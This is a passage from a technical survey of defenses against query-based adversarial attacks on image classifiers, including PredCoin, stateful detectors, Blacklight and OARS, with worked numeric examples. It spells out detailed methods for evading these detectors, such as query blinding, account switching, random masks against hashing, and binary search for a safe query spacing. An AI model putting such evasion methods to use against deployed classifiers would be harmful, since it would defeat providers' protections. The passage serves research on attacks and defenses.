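An attacker can also ignore the scores and use a hard-label attack. AAA, the Dashed Line Defense and Random Logit Scaling don't change the labels, so the attack gets the same answers as it would from an undefended model. All three teams acknowledge this. Chen and colleagues considered it a minor problem because hard-label attacks took thousands of queries, and Dashtbani and colleagues still made a similar argument in 2026.

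For untargeted attacks, that argument is out of date. DPAttack, which uses only labels, fooled an ImageNet ResNet-50 on almost every image within 1,000 queries. With the same type of classifier and perturbation budget (0.05), Random Logit Scaling limited Square Attack to a 48.5% success rate. An attacker who noticed the defense could switch to DPAttack and do about twice as well. Distorting scores may still help against targeted attacks, which remain much harder with labels alone.

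### Flipping labels near the boundary

*PredCoin* (Guo, Yadlapalli and colleagues, 2021) defends against hard-label attacks by changing some of the labels the model returns. It targets the step in which HopSkipJump queries the model with perturbed copies of an image at the decision boundary, then adds or subtracts each perturbation according to its label. PredCoin uses a second, small neural network to recognize these queries from the model's three highest scores. When the network flags a query, PredCoin returns the runner-up label half of the time. HopSkipJump is then as likely to add each perturbation as to subtract it, so the sum tends towards zero.

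On ImageNet, PredCoin raised the median l-infinity distance between HopSkipJump's adversarial images and the originals from 0.006 to 0.122 after 50,000 queries. On small photographs, it raised the distance only from 0.006 to 0.043, so an attacker allowed a distance of up to 0.05 would still have succeeded on more than half of them.

PredCoin lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points on small photographs and by 6.3 points on ImageNet. Since it changes the labels of only half the photographs it flags, it must have flagged at least an eighth of ordinary ImageNet photographs. An ordinary photograph that is ambiguous to the model can have nearly the same top scores as an attacker's query.

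Guo and colleagues tested adaptive attacks themselves. The attacker could adjust only about 6% of the queries to get past the second network. Repeating queries worked much better, and five or more repeats were enough to defeat the defense. If the same image gets different labels, the attacker knows that PredCoin has flagged it and can then aim for the flagged zone around the boundary instead of the boundary itself. An image in that zone gets the wrong label only half of the time, but the attacker can send it again.

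To fix this, Guo and colleagues decided each flip from the image itself, using a digit computed inside the model, so that identical queries always get the same label. This defeated repeated queries in most of their tests. But those tests used exactly the same image each time, and an attacker could instead change one pixel by one brightness step with each query, as they could against noise fixed by a secret key.

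### The parallel with membership inference

Defenses against membership inference, in which an attacker tries to determine whether a record was in the training data, failed in a similar way. MemGuard, from 2019, alters a model's confidence scores but not its labels, an approach that Choquette-Choo and colleagues call confidence masking. It weakened attacks that used the scores but had almost no effect on their label-only attack.

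They explain why with logistic regression, a simple classifier that computes a number s = w · x + b and converts it into a confidence score. The distance from the input x to the decision boundary is |s| / ‖w‖. Since ‖w‖ is the same for every input, the distance carries the same information as the confidence. This holds only roughly for deep networks, but closely enough for the attack to work.

HAMP, a later defense, goes further than MemGuard. It trains the model to be less confident, then replaces the scores in each answer with scores the model gave to random noise images, arranged so that the classes keep their original ranking. The sizes of the scores then reveal nothing about the input. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, August 2026) reproduced an earlier team's attack on HAMP. The attack sends 18 versions of an image, some mirrored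 and some shifted by four pixels, and records which ones get the label recorded in the training data. A small classifier, trained on the attacker's own copies of the model, uses the 18 results to make a guess.

The attack identified 28.5% of the records that had been in the training data and wrongly flagged 0.1% of those that hadn't. All of these records had deliberately wrong labels, such as a dog labelled "cat". A model that repeats such a label has probably memorized the record, so ordinary records should be harder to detect.

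Hiding confidence scores fails against both adversarial examples and membership inference because attackers can use the labels of nearby inputs to estimate how far an image is from the decision boundary. An attacker making an adversarial example uses this distance to search for a misclassified image, which exists whether or not the provider hides the scores, and can tell from the label when the search has succeeded. In membership inference, the distance is only statistical evidence about whether the image was in the training data, and the attacker gets no confirmation.

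Membership inference and adversarial examples also have different remedies. Membership inference depends on the model treating its training records differently from other inputs, and Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that their attacks weakened as the training set grew. Only two defenses helped much: strong regularization, which discourages overfitting, and differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the model. Neither is designed to move the decision boundary away from ordinary images, which is the aim of adversarial training. Misleading scores would also be no use against the attack on HAMP, because the attack fixes its 18 queries in advance and does not use scores to guide a search.

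## The first detector of query sequences

PredCoin examines one query at a time. Detectors before 2019 did the same, looking for finished adversarial examples, and worked poorly. Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed a stateful detector, which judges a query by what the same customer has sent before. One slightly noisy picture of a dog is weak evidence of an attack, but hundreds of nearly identical ones suggest that somebody is working out how to get the picture misclassified.

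Chen and colleagues' detector was closely similar to one other, PRADA, which looked for model extraction by checking whether the distances between a customer's queries followed a normal distribution. An attacker could evade PRADA by adding dummy queries until the distances fit that distribution. Their detector compares each query only with the most similar stored queries, so unrelated queries in between don't hide an attack, as long as the store is large enough to keep the old ones.

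### How the detector works

The service keeps a separate store of recent queries for each account. When a new image arrives, it does the following:

1. A neural network called a similarity encoder turns the image into a list of 256 numbers.
2. The detector finds the 50 stored queries whose lists are closest to the new one, by l2 distance, and averages the 50 distances.
3. If the average is below a threshold, the service flags the query, bans the account and clears its store. Otherwise the customer gets an answer as usual.

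Suppose the encoder produced only two numbers and the detector used the three nearest queries. An account has stored queries at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (6, 8), and a new one arrives at (1, 1). The three nearest are 1.41, 1 and 1 away, for an average of 1.14. This is below the real detector's threshold of 1.44, so the service would ban the account.

The encoder is meant to give two versions of the same picture similar lists of numbers even when their pixels differ. If the detector compared the images directly, an attacker could evade it by slightly shifting or rotating a picture, which greatly increases the l2 distance from the original. The provider would also have to keep a full copy of every customer's images, which would take up space and put the customers' privacy at risk.

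Chen and colleagues built the encoder from a small network that they had first trained to classify photographs. They replaced its last layer and trained it further on pairs of images. A similar pair was a photograph and an altered copy of it, for example a brighter or slightly rotated one, while a dissimilar pair was two different photographs. With e₁ and e₂ for the encodings of a similar pair, and e₃ and e₄ for those of a dissimilar pair, the training minimized a contrastive loss:

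‖e₁ − e₂‖² + max(0, 10 − ‖e₃ − e₄‖²)

The first term pulls the similar pair together, and the second pushes the dissimilar pair apart until their distance reaches √10, or about 3.2. At a distance of 2, a similar pair adds 4 to the loss and a dissimilar pair adds 6. At a distance of 4, a dissimilar pair adds nothing.

To set the threshold, Chen and colleagues imagined a customer sending the classifier's whole training set in random order, and allowed the detector to flag 0.1% of it. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. It has 50,000 training images, so the detector was allowed 50 false alarms. Comparing each query with more neighbours permits a higher threshold at the same false positive rate, which forces attackers to space their queries further apart. But the detector can't flag anything until it has stored as many queries as there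 are neighbours in the comparison. The threshold rose steeply up to about 50 neighbours and then levelled off, so they chose 50.

A customer loses their account after a single flag, so even a false positive rate of 0.1% per query is a concern. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a real service may need a lower rate. Some honest customers also send similar images all day, and *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* gives stills from a CCTV camera as an example.

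### Counting lost accounts

Chen and colleagues counted the accounts an attacker lost, because an attacker who loses one can open another and continue from the same image. They assumed that an attacker could open any number of accounts, each at some cost. After each detection in their tests, they emptied the store of past queries and let the attack continue, as it would from a new account.

They first ran two unmodified attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 92% accuracy. Both attacks were targeted, used only the classifier's predicted labels, and had an l-infinity budget of 0.05.

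| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Average detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 |
| Boundary Attack | 100% | 14,720 | 288 |

Both attacks averaged 51 queries per detection, the fewest this detector allows. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2022) points out that a detector which needs k stored queries and then clears its store can flag at most one query in every k + 1. Here k was 50, so the detector was catching each account at the first opportunity, and it worked like a limit of 50 undetected queries per account. NES lost 22 times as many accounts as the Boundary Attack only because it sent 22 times as many queries.

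This also explains why Li and colleagues judged the detector harshly. They tested it against five targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 and found that it flagged less than 2% of the attackers' queries, but its design allows it to flag no more than 1.96%. The attackers, who carried on from new accounts, succeeded on 78% to 100% of images within 100,000 queries. Li and colleagues consider a detector that misses 98% of queries a failure because they assume that attackers can easily get many accounts. If each account is expensive, a detector that flags the same share of queries could be quite effective.

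Zheng and colleagues applied the detector to larger images and a different attack. In adversarial reprogramming, an attacker finds a patterned frame that makes a model do another job for free. For example, a model built to recognize everyday objects might be made to sort pictures of skin lesions. Finding the frame takes many similar queries. On AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, one such attack took 51,480 queries and triggered 980 detections, 97% of the possible maximum. The detector worked even though its encoder was only 63% accurate at telling similar pairs from dissimilar ones.

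The attacker did much better by preparing the frame on a substitute model and using the target only to refine it. This took 8,580 queries and triggered 148 detections, and the reprogrammed model was slightly more accurate, at 81.2% instead of 79.7%. The detector still made 88% of the detections it could have made, but it had fewer opportunities because there were fewer queries. Zheng and colleagues didn't test an attacker who tried to evade the detector.

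### Query blinding

Chen and colleagues called their method query blinding, after the blind signatures used in cryptography. It is meant to get the model's answer for an image x without sending x or any image the detector would treat as similar to x. A blinding function turns x into one or more random variants that are far enough from x to avoid a match, and a revealing function works out the answer for x from the model's answers for the variants.

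In the simplest case, the blinding function slightly brightens or darkens the image by a random amount. This doesn't change what the image shows, so the revealing function returns the model's label unchanged. Chen and colleagues tried eight such alterations, including rotation, cropping, contrast and random noise. They had trained the encoder on the same eight, which gave the defender a considerable advantage.

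Blinding with two queries is more powerful if the service returns scores. The attacker picks a random direction r and sends two images some way off in that direction, x + d·r and x + (d + t)·r, where t is small. If the scores are y₀ and y₁, and the model behaves roughly like a straight line over that distance, then

score at x ≈ y₀ + (d/t) · (y₀ − y₁)

In the two-pixel model from earlier, let x be (0.50, 0.50), where "dog" scores 0.40. The attacker instead queries (0.80, 0.50) and (0.90, 0.50), so d is 0.3 and t is 0.1, and gets 0.64 and 0.72. The formula gives 0.64 + 3 × (0.64 − 0.72) = 0.40, the score at x. The two queries are similar, but the detector needs 50 similar ones, and the next pair lies in another direction. Chen and colleagues found that NES could succeed against their detector this way. They therefore limit their defense to services that return only labels, and justify this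 limit by calling that setting the most realistic.

For label-only attacks, Chen and colleagues also trained an auto-encoder, a neural network that normally learns to reproduce its input, to do the blinding. It took an image and some random numbers, and learned to produce versions of the image whose pixels differed as much as possible, up to an l2 distance of 10, while a classifier still gave them the original label. The attacker doesn't need the target model to train the auto-encoder. They used a separate classifier that they had trained on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images.

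Each attack could make up to 200,000 queries. The NES variants queried each point only twice, instead of 50 times, to estimate its score. The averages cover successful attacks only, and the last column is queries divided by detections.

| Attack and blinding | Success rate | Queries | Detections | Queries per lost account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, small brightness changes | 55% | 13,500 | 264 | 51 |
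| NES, larger brightness changes | 43% | 24,500 | 481 | 51 |
| NES, auto-encoder | 76% | 13,400 | 97 | 138 |
| Boundary Attack, brightness changes | 2% | 24,100 | 473 | 51 |
| Boundary Attack, auto-encoder | 61% | 34,200 | 240 | 143 |

Changing the brightness didn't help queries evade the detector, which still caught every account on its 51st query. NES lost far fewer accounts than before, but only because the attack was shorter. The auto-encoder did make queries harder to detect, since each account lasted nearly three times as long. The Boundary Attack performed poorly with brightness changes because it sets its step length from earlier answers. Blinding made those answers misleading, so the steps shrank until the attack stalled.

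The detector's encoder helped it catch attacks that made larger brightness changes. The detector caught that attack 481 times with the encoder, but only 60 times when it compared pixels directly. It caught the auto-encoder attack 97 times with the encoder and 12 times without it. The two versions did equally well on small changes.

Chen and colleagues concluded that blinding weakens the defense but does not defeat it. The figure of 97 accounts slightly understates the attacker's losses, because it leaves out the accounts lost on the 24% of images where the attack failed. The team also tried a hybrid, untargeted attack, which collected labels at widely spaced points, trained a substitute model on them, and attacked the substitute. It lost only 82 accounts but succeeded on just 14% of images.

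Chen and colleagues also tested the detector together with the defense they recommend against transfer attacks, a classifier trained on adversarial examples from other models. The success rate of a simple transfer attack fell from 73.8% to 14.4%, but the classifier's error rate on ordinary images nearly doubled, from 7.8% to 14.6%. The Boundary Attack still succeeded on 95% of images, with 391 detections.

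### What each ban gives away

The auto-encoder learned to change pixels, not to fool the encoder, which the provider keeps secret. An attacker can't see the 256 numbers the encoder produces for an image, but each ban tells them that their last query was close to 50 earlier ones. Chen and colleagues estimated how much an attacker could learn from bans.

The attacker first has to send 50 queries to fill the store, which reveal nothing. After that, each query either triggers a ban or doesn't. If each has a probability p of triggering one, the position of the query that does so carries, on average,

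[−p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)] / p

bits of information. At p = 1/2 that is only 2 bits, for 52 queries. A smaller p makes the position harder to predict and so more informative, but it also takes more queries. The most information per query comes at p of about 1/18, which yields 5.6 bits for 50 + 18 = 68 queries. Training a copy of a network typically takes tens or hundreds of thousands of examples, so Chen and colleagues expected that copying the encoder would cost thousands of accounts.

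A provider can reduce the leak by delaying the ban. If it bans accounts only when their number of queries reaches a power of two, and no customer sends more than about a million, a ban can come at only 21 possible moments, so its timing reveals at most 4.4 bits. But some accounts can then send nearly twice as many queries before the ban. Checking more often, each time the count has grown by 10%, would limit this increase to 10% and reduce the auto-encoder's 97 lost accounts only to about 88.

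The arithmetic is right for copying the encoder, but an attacker who wants to avoid bans needs only a rough idea of how far apart to keep the queries. Finding the smallest safe spacing among 64 candidates takes six yes-or-no answers, and so in principle at most six accounts. Later attacks that learn from a detector's rejections use the same principle. An attacker could also train an encoder locally by the published method and use it to train a better auto-encoder, without needing any accounts. Chen and colleagues mention this possibility but didn't test it.

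### Two to 21 accounts

In 2023, Feng and colleagues tested the same detector on CIFAR-10 and beat it without any blinding. They first checked whether the detector compared queries across accounts. The attacker sends one image repeatedly from a first account until the service bans that account, then sends the same image from a second account. If the service flags that query too, it compares queries across all its customers. If not, it stores each account's queries separately, and the attacker can run an ordinary attack and change accounts after each ban.

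The counts below include the roughly 50 queries and one account used for this test. SurFree tries random search directions instead of estimating a gradient. QEBA is a version of HopSkipJump that draws its perturbations from a smaller set of directions. Square Attack succeeded on 98% of images, and the other attacks succeeded on all of them.

| Attack | What the attacker sees | Goal | Distance | Queries | Accounts |
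|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | all scores | any wrong class | l-infinity | 67 | 2 |
| SurFree | label | any wrong class | l2 | 146 | 3 |
| Boundary Attack | label | any wrong class | l2 | 680 | 14 |
| NES | all scores | chosen class | l-infinity | 861 | 18 |
| QEBA | label | chosen class | l2 | 948 | 19 |
| HopSkipJump | label | chosen class | l2 | 1,063 | 21 |

Both studies tested NES and the Boundary Attack, but in different forms. Chen and colleagues used the label-only version of NES, while Feng and colleagues gave NES the model's real scores, which explains much of the drop from 325,200 queries to 861. The Boundary Attack had to reach a chosen class in 2019, whereas any wrong class counted in 2023.

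The budgets also differ. Feng and colleagues followed Li and colleagues in using an l2 budget of 0.05 "normalized" by the size of the image. If this means dividing the distance by the square root of the number of values in the image, the budget is an ordinary l2 distance of 2.77. No other reading makes sense for images this small. Every image within an l-infinity distance of 0.05 meets this budget, and so do many others, so it is easier to satisfy than an l-infinity budget of 0.05.

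NES and Square Attack used scores, and Chen and colleagues had said their detector couldn't handle attacks that did. QEBA and HopSkipJump are the fairest comparison with the best blinded attack of 2019, because they were targeted and used only labels. They needed 19 and 21 accounts, compared with 97 for the 2019 attack. The difference comes partly from the easier budget and partly from better attacks.

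Chen and colleagues cited an early version of HopSkipJump but tested only the original Boundary Attack, reasoning that the newer attacks were more efficient but did basically the same thing. But the detector catches every account on its 51st query, so an attacker needs one account for every 51 queries, and a more efficient attack needs fewer accounts. The newest untargeted attacks may not trigger the detector at all. DPAttack's median on an ImageNet ResNet-50 was 39 queries, so at least half of its attacks would finish before the detector had stored enough queries to make a comparison. An attacker who will accept any misclassified image can send ordinary photographs to a classifier with 92% accuracy and expect an error after about 13.

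The provider could compare each query with fewer than 50 neighbours, but it would then have to lower the threshold to avoid flagging honest customers more often, and attackers could space their queries more closely. Storing all customers' queries together would stop attackers from starting over with each new account. But Li and colleagues found that this detector's search time grows in proportion to the number of stored queries, so a busy service would need a much faster way to compare images.

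## Blacklight: matching queries by fingerprint

Li and colleagues presented Blacklight at the USENIX Security conference in 2022. They designed it to quickly search a single store of all customers' queries. Blacklight reduces each image to 50 numbers and rejects the image if too many of them match those of an earlier image.

### One store, and rejections instead of bans

Li and colleagues point out that an attacker with many accounts can avoid bans. An attacker who learns that Chen and colleagues' detector bans an account after about 50 queries can send only 30 from each. Storing the queries from all accounts together would prevent this, but the detector took 12 seconds to compare one small photograph with a million stored ones, while the classifier took 0.05 seconds to label it. Comparing raw pixels took 23 minutes for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Li and colleagues wanted a defense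 that could serve a company like Facebook, which they say handles 300 million images a day.

Perceptual hashes are much faster. Websites use these short codes, which stay nearly the same when somebody crops or brightens a picture, to find copies of known images. But they match too many images to be useful for detecting attacks. One such hash, dhash, flagged more than 10% of ordinary photographs from Flickr and 67% of a set of video frames. Li and colleagues needed a code that matches only when two images are almost identical.

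Blacklight rejects suspicious queries instead of banning accounts. If it flags a customer's query by mistake, the customer loses only that answer. An attacker also gains nothing from extra accounts. But Blacklight has to catch nearly every query in an attack, because the attacker can use any answer that gets through.

### From pixels to 50 hashes

Blacklight processes each image as follows, with pixel values on the usual scale from 0 to 255:

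1. Round every number x in the image down to one of a few levels, using the formula ⌊((x + salt) mod 255) / q⌋. The step q is 50. The salt is a secret random number, different for each position in the image but the same for every query.
2. Write the levels in one long row and slide a window of 20 along it, one place at a time. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 numbers, which gives 3,053 overlapping windows. For ImageNet photographs, the window covers 50 numbers.
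3. Put each window through a cryptographic hash function, together with a second secret salt. The function turns the window into a large number, called a hash. Identical windows always give the same hash, and windows that differ in a single level give unrelated ones.
4. Keep the 50 largest hashes as the image's fingerprint.
5. Reject the query if its fingerprint shares more than 25 hashes with any one stored fingerprint. Otherwise, send the original image to the model.

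The store lists each hash with the queries that contained it, so a search takes 50 lookups however many queries are stored. With a million queries stored, Blacklight took 4 to 8 milliseconds to process a CIFAR-10 image. Each fingerprint takes up 1.6 kilobytes, so the fingerprints for 300 million images a day would need about 480 gigabytes. The provider is expected to clear the store every day or two.

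This small example uses a greyscale image whose nine pixels have the values 210, 30, 120, 80, 160, 145, 60, 95 and 230. There is no salt, the window covers three pixels, and the hashes are invented. Blacklight keeps the four largest hashes and rejects a query that shares more than two of them with an earlier query.

| Query | Levels | Hashes of the seven windows | Fingerprint | Shared hashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
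| Original | 4 0 2 1 3 2 1 1 4 | 17, 88, 45, 93, 62, 71, 29 | 93, 88, 71, 62 | – |
| Every pixel raised by 3 | 4 0 2 1 3 2 1 1 4 | 17, 88, 45, 93, 62, 71, 29 | 93, 88, 71, 62 | 4 |
| Sixth pixel raised by 5 | 4 0 2 1 3 3 1 1 4 | 17, 88, 45, 8, 54, 76, 29 | 88, 76, 54, 45 | 1 |

Raising every pixel by 3 moves none of them across a boundary between levels, so the fingerprint stays the same and Blacklight rejects the query. Raising only the sixth pixel, from 145 to 150, crosses a boundary and changes all three windows that contain that pixel. This query gets through even though it is closer to the original, at an l2 distance of 5 brightness steps instead of 9.

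The first salt hides the boundaries from the attacker. Without it, they would lie at 50, 100, 150 and so on, and the attacker could look for pixels just below them. When the boundaries are hidden, a change of 5 steps crosses one only about one time in ten, but a change of exactly 50 steps always does, whatever the salt.

In a real photograph, one changed number affects only 20 of the 3,053 windows. What matters is the share of windows that two images have in common, since their fingerprints share roughly the same proportion of hashes. In their 2020 preprint, Li and colleagues derive an upper bound on the chance that Blacklight flags a pair. If D of the N windows differ, the bound is

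Σ C(N − D, k) · C(D, 50 − k) / C(N, 50), summed over k from 26 to 50

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This is the chance of getting more than 25 unchanged windows in a random draw of 50. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, it is 99.8% when 70% of the windows are unchanged and 0.1% when 30% are. The rates that Li and colleagues measured followed the bound closely, so Blacklight in effect rejects a query if more than about half of its windows match those of one earlier query.

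### What Blacklight stopped

Li and colleagues ran eight targeted attacks on four classifiers. These are some of the results on CIFAR-10, where each attack could send up to 100,000 queries. ECO is a score-based attack that searches without estimating a gradient.

| Attack | Success without Blacklight | Queries before first detection | Share of queries flagged | Success with Blacklight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
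| NES, scores | 100% | 2 | 98.3% | 0% |
| NES, labels only | 89% | 2 | 98.7% | 0% |
| ECO | 89% | 2 | 99.4% | 0% |
| HopSkipJump | 100% | 7 | 97.1% | 0% |
| SurFree | 100% | 8 | 96.8% | 0% |
| Boundary Attack | 95% | 25 | 64.4% | 0% |

Blacklight usually detects an attack after 2 to 6 queries according to the preprint, which covers five attacks, and after 2 to 9 according to the published paper. The Boundary Attack is the exception because it starts far from the original and takes long steps at first, but it never succeeded, even in a longer test with a million queries. Feng and colleagues later confirmed the 0% success rate for standard attacks and for query blinding.

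Blacklight rarely rejected queries from honest customers. It flagged less than 0.1% of the ordinary images in each of the four datasets. After Li and colleagues removed exact duplicates, it flagged 0.37% of Flickr photographs found with the same search word and 1.74% of frames from videos of faces. They also adapted Blacklight to text by turning each word of a film review into a list of numbers, and this version stopped three attacks on a text classifier.

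The 0% success rate is weaker evidence about determined attackers than it seems. If 2.9% of HopSkipJump's queries got through, an attacker who sent 100,000 would receive about 2,900 answers, more than twice the 1,205 queries that the attack needed on average without a defense. These were probably the wrong answers, because HopSkipJump needs the labels of many images close to one point, and Blacklight rejects those queries. An attack designed for a service that answers every query has no sensible way to continue without those labels, but an attacker who expects rejections can design an attack that handles them.

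### The designers' own adaptive attacks

Li and colleagues tried to break Blacklight by adding noise to the queries, or by shifting, rotating and zooming them. They report that it detected 100% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but they counted an attack as detected if Blacklight flagged even one of its queries. This is a weak test of a defense that only rejects individual queries, because an attacker can send another query after one is rejected.

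Larger perturbation budgets let some attacks finish without a single flagged query. At three times the usual l2 budget, Blacklight missed 45% of HopSkipJump attacks on CIFAR-10 and 25% of Boundary Attacks. Lowering the threshold from 25 shared hashes to 15 cut these figures to 20% and 0%, but raised the false positive rate to 0.74%.

Li and colleagues also simulated an attacker who could learn the exact gradient from each answer. They ran two standard attacks with full access to the model and counted each step as one query. The Carlini-Wagner attack took 6.3 queries on average, and Blacklight detected it every time. Projected gradient descent took 3.1 queries, and Blacklight detected it 81% of the time. No real attack learns a full gradient from one query, but DPAttack's median of 39 queries is much closer to these simulated attacks than to the real ones that Li and colleagues tested, which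 mostly needed thousands.

An attacker can stop after each rejection and wait for the provider to clear the store. On CIFAR-10, an attacker using HopSkipJump would have had to wait 1,092 times, or about three years if the provider clears the store daily. The attack would advance by roughly one query a day, so an attack that needs only 39 queries would take less than six weeks. The attacker could also work on many unrelated images at once.

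### Probes that are slightly too wide

The first version of Feng and colleagues' paper, from March 2023, showed that the standard attacks were closer to success than their 0% success rate suggested. By adjusting the parameters of an existing attack, they reduced the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 classifier protected by Blacklight from 82.2% to 6.4%, without having to reverse the hash function or learn the salts.

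A change of parameters can do this because of how the fingerprint is computed. A number that moves by δ brightness steps crosses a boundary with a probability of about δ/50, and a window stays the same only if none of its 20 numbers crosses one. With NES's usual noise of 0.001, two noisy copies of an image differ by about 0.3 steps per number. Nearly 90% of the windows stay the same, and the copies share more than 40 of their 50 hashes. With noise of 0.01, the copies still look identical to a person but differ by about 3 steps per number. At most 30% of the windows stay the same, and the copies share about 15 hashes, well below the threshold.

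NES rarely failed with noise of 0.01 in Qin and colleagues' tests. Li and colleagues had tried raising NES's learning rate more than a thousandfold, which ruined the attack and didn't help it evade Blacklight. If the learning rate means the length of each step, this is to be expected, because longer steps move the image further between gradient estimates but leave the probes within each estimate as close together as before.

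Feng and colleagues' final version goes further, with attacks called OARS that learn from rejections how far apart to keep their queries.

A newer attack, DPAttack, seems to evade Blacklight without being designed to. Liu and colleagues report that Blacklight detected none of their runs. DPAttack moves every pixel value up or down by the same amount, which is large enough that changing the pattern of ups and downs throughout the image changes most windows. But attacks of this family flip smaller and smaller parts of the pattern as they go on. Two late queries at the same distance from the original should therefore share most of their windows, and Blacklight should reject the second. Many runs end before that stage, which would explain a low detection rate but hardly a rate of zero, so the result needs an independent check.

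### One changed number in every window

Li and colleagues also designed an attack on the fingerprint itself. To evade a match, the attacker changes at least one number in each window by a full rounding step. This succeeded on up to 25% of images against a version of Blacklight without the first salt, but on none when the salt was used. An attacker who knew the rounding step and the window size did get queries past Blacklight, but still had no success within 100,000 queries. Li and colleagues concluded that the changes needed to avoid detection made the model's answers useless for the attack.

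In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang later used a very similar attack to get past Blacklight at its recommended settings, with a random salt. They divide the row of numbers into blocks as long as Blacklight's window. For each query, they pick one number at random in every block and raise or lower it by the rounding step. They call these random changes a mask and combine them with the Boundary Attack. The paper illustrates the attack with one adversarial image, which shows that it can work but not how often.

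A CIFAR-10 photograph has 153 full blocks of 20 numbers. Changing one number in each by 50 steps, or 0.196 on the scale from 0 to 1, gives an l2 distance of

0.196 × √153 ≈ 2.4

This distance is just within the l2 budget of 2.77 that Li and colleagues used, even if the mask stays in the finished image. The mask exceeds an l-infinity budget of 0.05, so an attacker with that budget would have to remove it at the end. Lee, Fang and Chang found that half a rounding step, which halves the distance, also works about 65% of the time.

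The two studies may disagree because Li and colleagues set their attacker a harder task than Blacklight does. They required every window to differ from the same window in all earlier attack queries, so the attacker had to find new changes for each query. In the preprint, the accumulated changes exceeded the perturbation budget after 23 queries. When Li and colleagues allowed as many shared hashes as Blacklight tolerates, the attacker could send 533 queries.

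Blacklight compares a query with each stored fingerprint separately and doesn't add up matches across fingerprints. An attacker can therefore reuse old changes, as long as no single earlier query shares too many of them. Random masks meet this condition without planning, and they don't have to get larger as the attacker sends more queries. If two queries are identical except for their masks, about 5% of their windows match, so they share two or three hashes out of 50.

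### What the hash leaves out

Lee, Fang and Chang trace the problem to a gap between two measures of similarity. The defender's intended measure, which they define as the smallest distance between any window of one image and any window of the other, is too slow to compute for millions of images, so the detector uses a fast approximation. An attacker looks for two images that are close by the intended measure but far apart by the approximation. Such a pair is a kind of adversarial example that fools the detector's comparison instead of the classifier.

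Blacklight's hash shows only whether two windows are identical after rounding. A window with one number changed by a full step lies at an l2 distance of 0.196 from the original. Two unrelated windows of random numbers would lie about 1.8 apart, nine times as far, but the hash comparison gives the same result for both pairs.

Li and colleagues chose a one-way hash for security, arguing that an attacker who can't reverse it can't alter a fingerprint without greatly altering the image. A one-way hash makes it hard to find a window that produces a particular hash, but an attacker who wants to avoid a match needs only a different hash, and changing a single level in the window produces one.

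Keeping more hashes would give a more exact estimate of how many windows two images share, but it wouldn't stop the attack, because the mask changes nearly all of the windows. Coarser rounding would force the attacker to make larger changes, and shorter windows would force the attacker to make more changes, but both also make unrelated images look alike to the detector. Li and colleagues found that the false positive rate began to rise above 0.1% as the rounding step approached 100, and also rose as the windows got shorter. Lee, Fang and Chang's detector instead adds fresh randomness to the rounding, so that an attacker can't rely on a fixed step.

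To build a mask, the attacker needs to know roughly what the rounding step and window size are. Lee, Fang and Chang say the attacker can find these by trial and error. Li and colleagues had described the procedure for a version of Blacklight without the first salt. The attacker runs a binary search, sending pairs of slightly different images and checking whether the service rejects the second of each pair.

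## OARS: attacks that learn from rejections

When Blacklight rejects a query, the attacker gets no answer but learns that the query was too close to an earlier one. If a slightly noisier copy of the same image gets through, the attacker also learns roughly how far apart queries need to be. Feng and colleagues used this information in a method called Oracle-guided Adaptive Rejection Sampling, or OARS. The oracle is the detector, because its response shows whether it accepted or rejected each query. Rejection sampling means drawing something at random, discarding it if it fails a test, and drawing again.

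OARS is a set of changes to existing attacks. The attacker doesn't need to know which detector a service uses, or whether it uses one. In Feng and colleagues' tests, the detector ran throughout, and the query counts include the queries used to study it.

### Finding the smallest safe spacing

The detector rejects queries that are too close together, but queries that are too far apart reveal little about the image the attacker cares about. Query blinding tries to solve this with random rotations and shifts, but their size isn't based on how close together queries can be without being rejected. OARS looks for the smallest spacing that the detector accepts.

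For NES, the spacing depends on the size of the random noise, σ. The attacker finds a suitable value by binary search:

1. Choose a lower and an upper limit for σ, and take the value halfway between them.
2. Send 20 copies of the image with noise of that size, and count the rejections.
3. If the detector rejected more than a tolerated share, usually between 0% and 5%, continue with the upper half of the range. Otherwise, continue with the lower half.
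4. After about ten rounds, use the upper limit of the remaining range.

Suppose the range starts at 0 to 0.032 and the attacker tolerates one rejection in 20. With invented rejection counts, the first four rounds might go like this:

| Round | Noise tried | Rejected | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0 of 20 | 0 to 0.016 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 3 of 20 | 0.008 to 0.016 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0 of 20 | 0.008 to 0.012 |
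| 4 | 0.010 | 0 of 20 | 0.008 to 0.010 |

After 80 queries, the attacker settles on 0.010. The search relies on one assumption, that rejections become rarer as the noise gets larger.

Some queries may still collide with earlier ones, so the attacker replaces each rejected query with a new random one, up to a set number of tries. If m queries get answers, the gradient estimate is

ĝ = (1 / σm) · Σᵢ L(x + σuᵢ) · uᵢ

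where L is the quantity the attacker wants to raise and the sum covers only the answered queries. The attacker then tunes the length of NES's usual step in the same way. If the detector rejects the new image, the attacker tries a step in a different direction.

The two-pixel model shows why both changes matter. Suppose a detector rejects any query within an l2 distance of 0.05 of one it has already answered, and it has answered the original, (0.50, 0.50). With σ at 0.01, the usual probes are about 0.01 from the original, so the detector rejects them all. With σ at 0.06, the same two draws of noise give four probes, and the detector answers them all. The dog scores are 0.436 and 0.364 for the first pair and 0.352 and 0.448 for the second. The two-sided formula used earlier then gives a gradient of (0.50, −0.25), the same as with the narrow probes.

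The usual step of 0.03 would end too close to the original, and steps of 0.05 and 0.07 would end too close to one of the probes. The defense accepts a step of 0.09, which is as long as three usual steps. This step takes the image to (0.59, 0.41), where the dog score is 0.508 and the model answers "dog".

Wide probes have no drawback in a straight-line model. On a real classifier, whose scores curve, they make the gradient estimate less accurate, and long steps can overshoot. The attacker therefore wants the narrowest spacing that gets past the defense.

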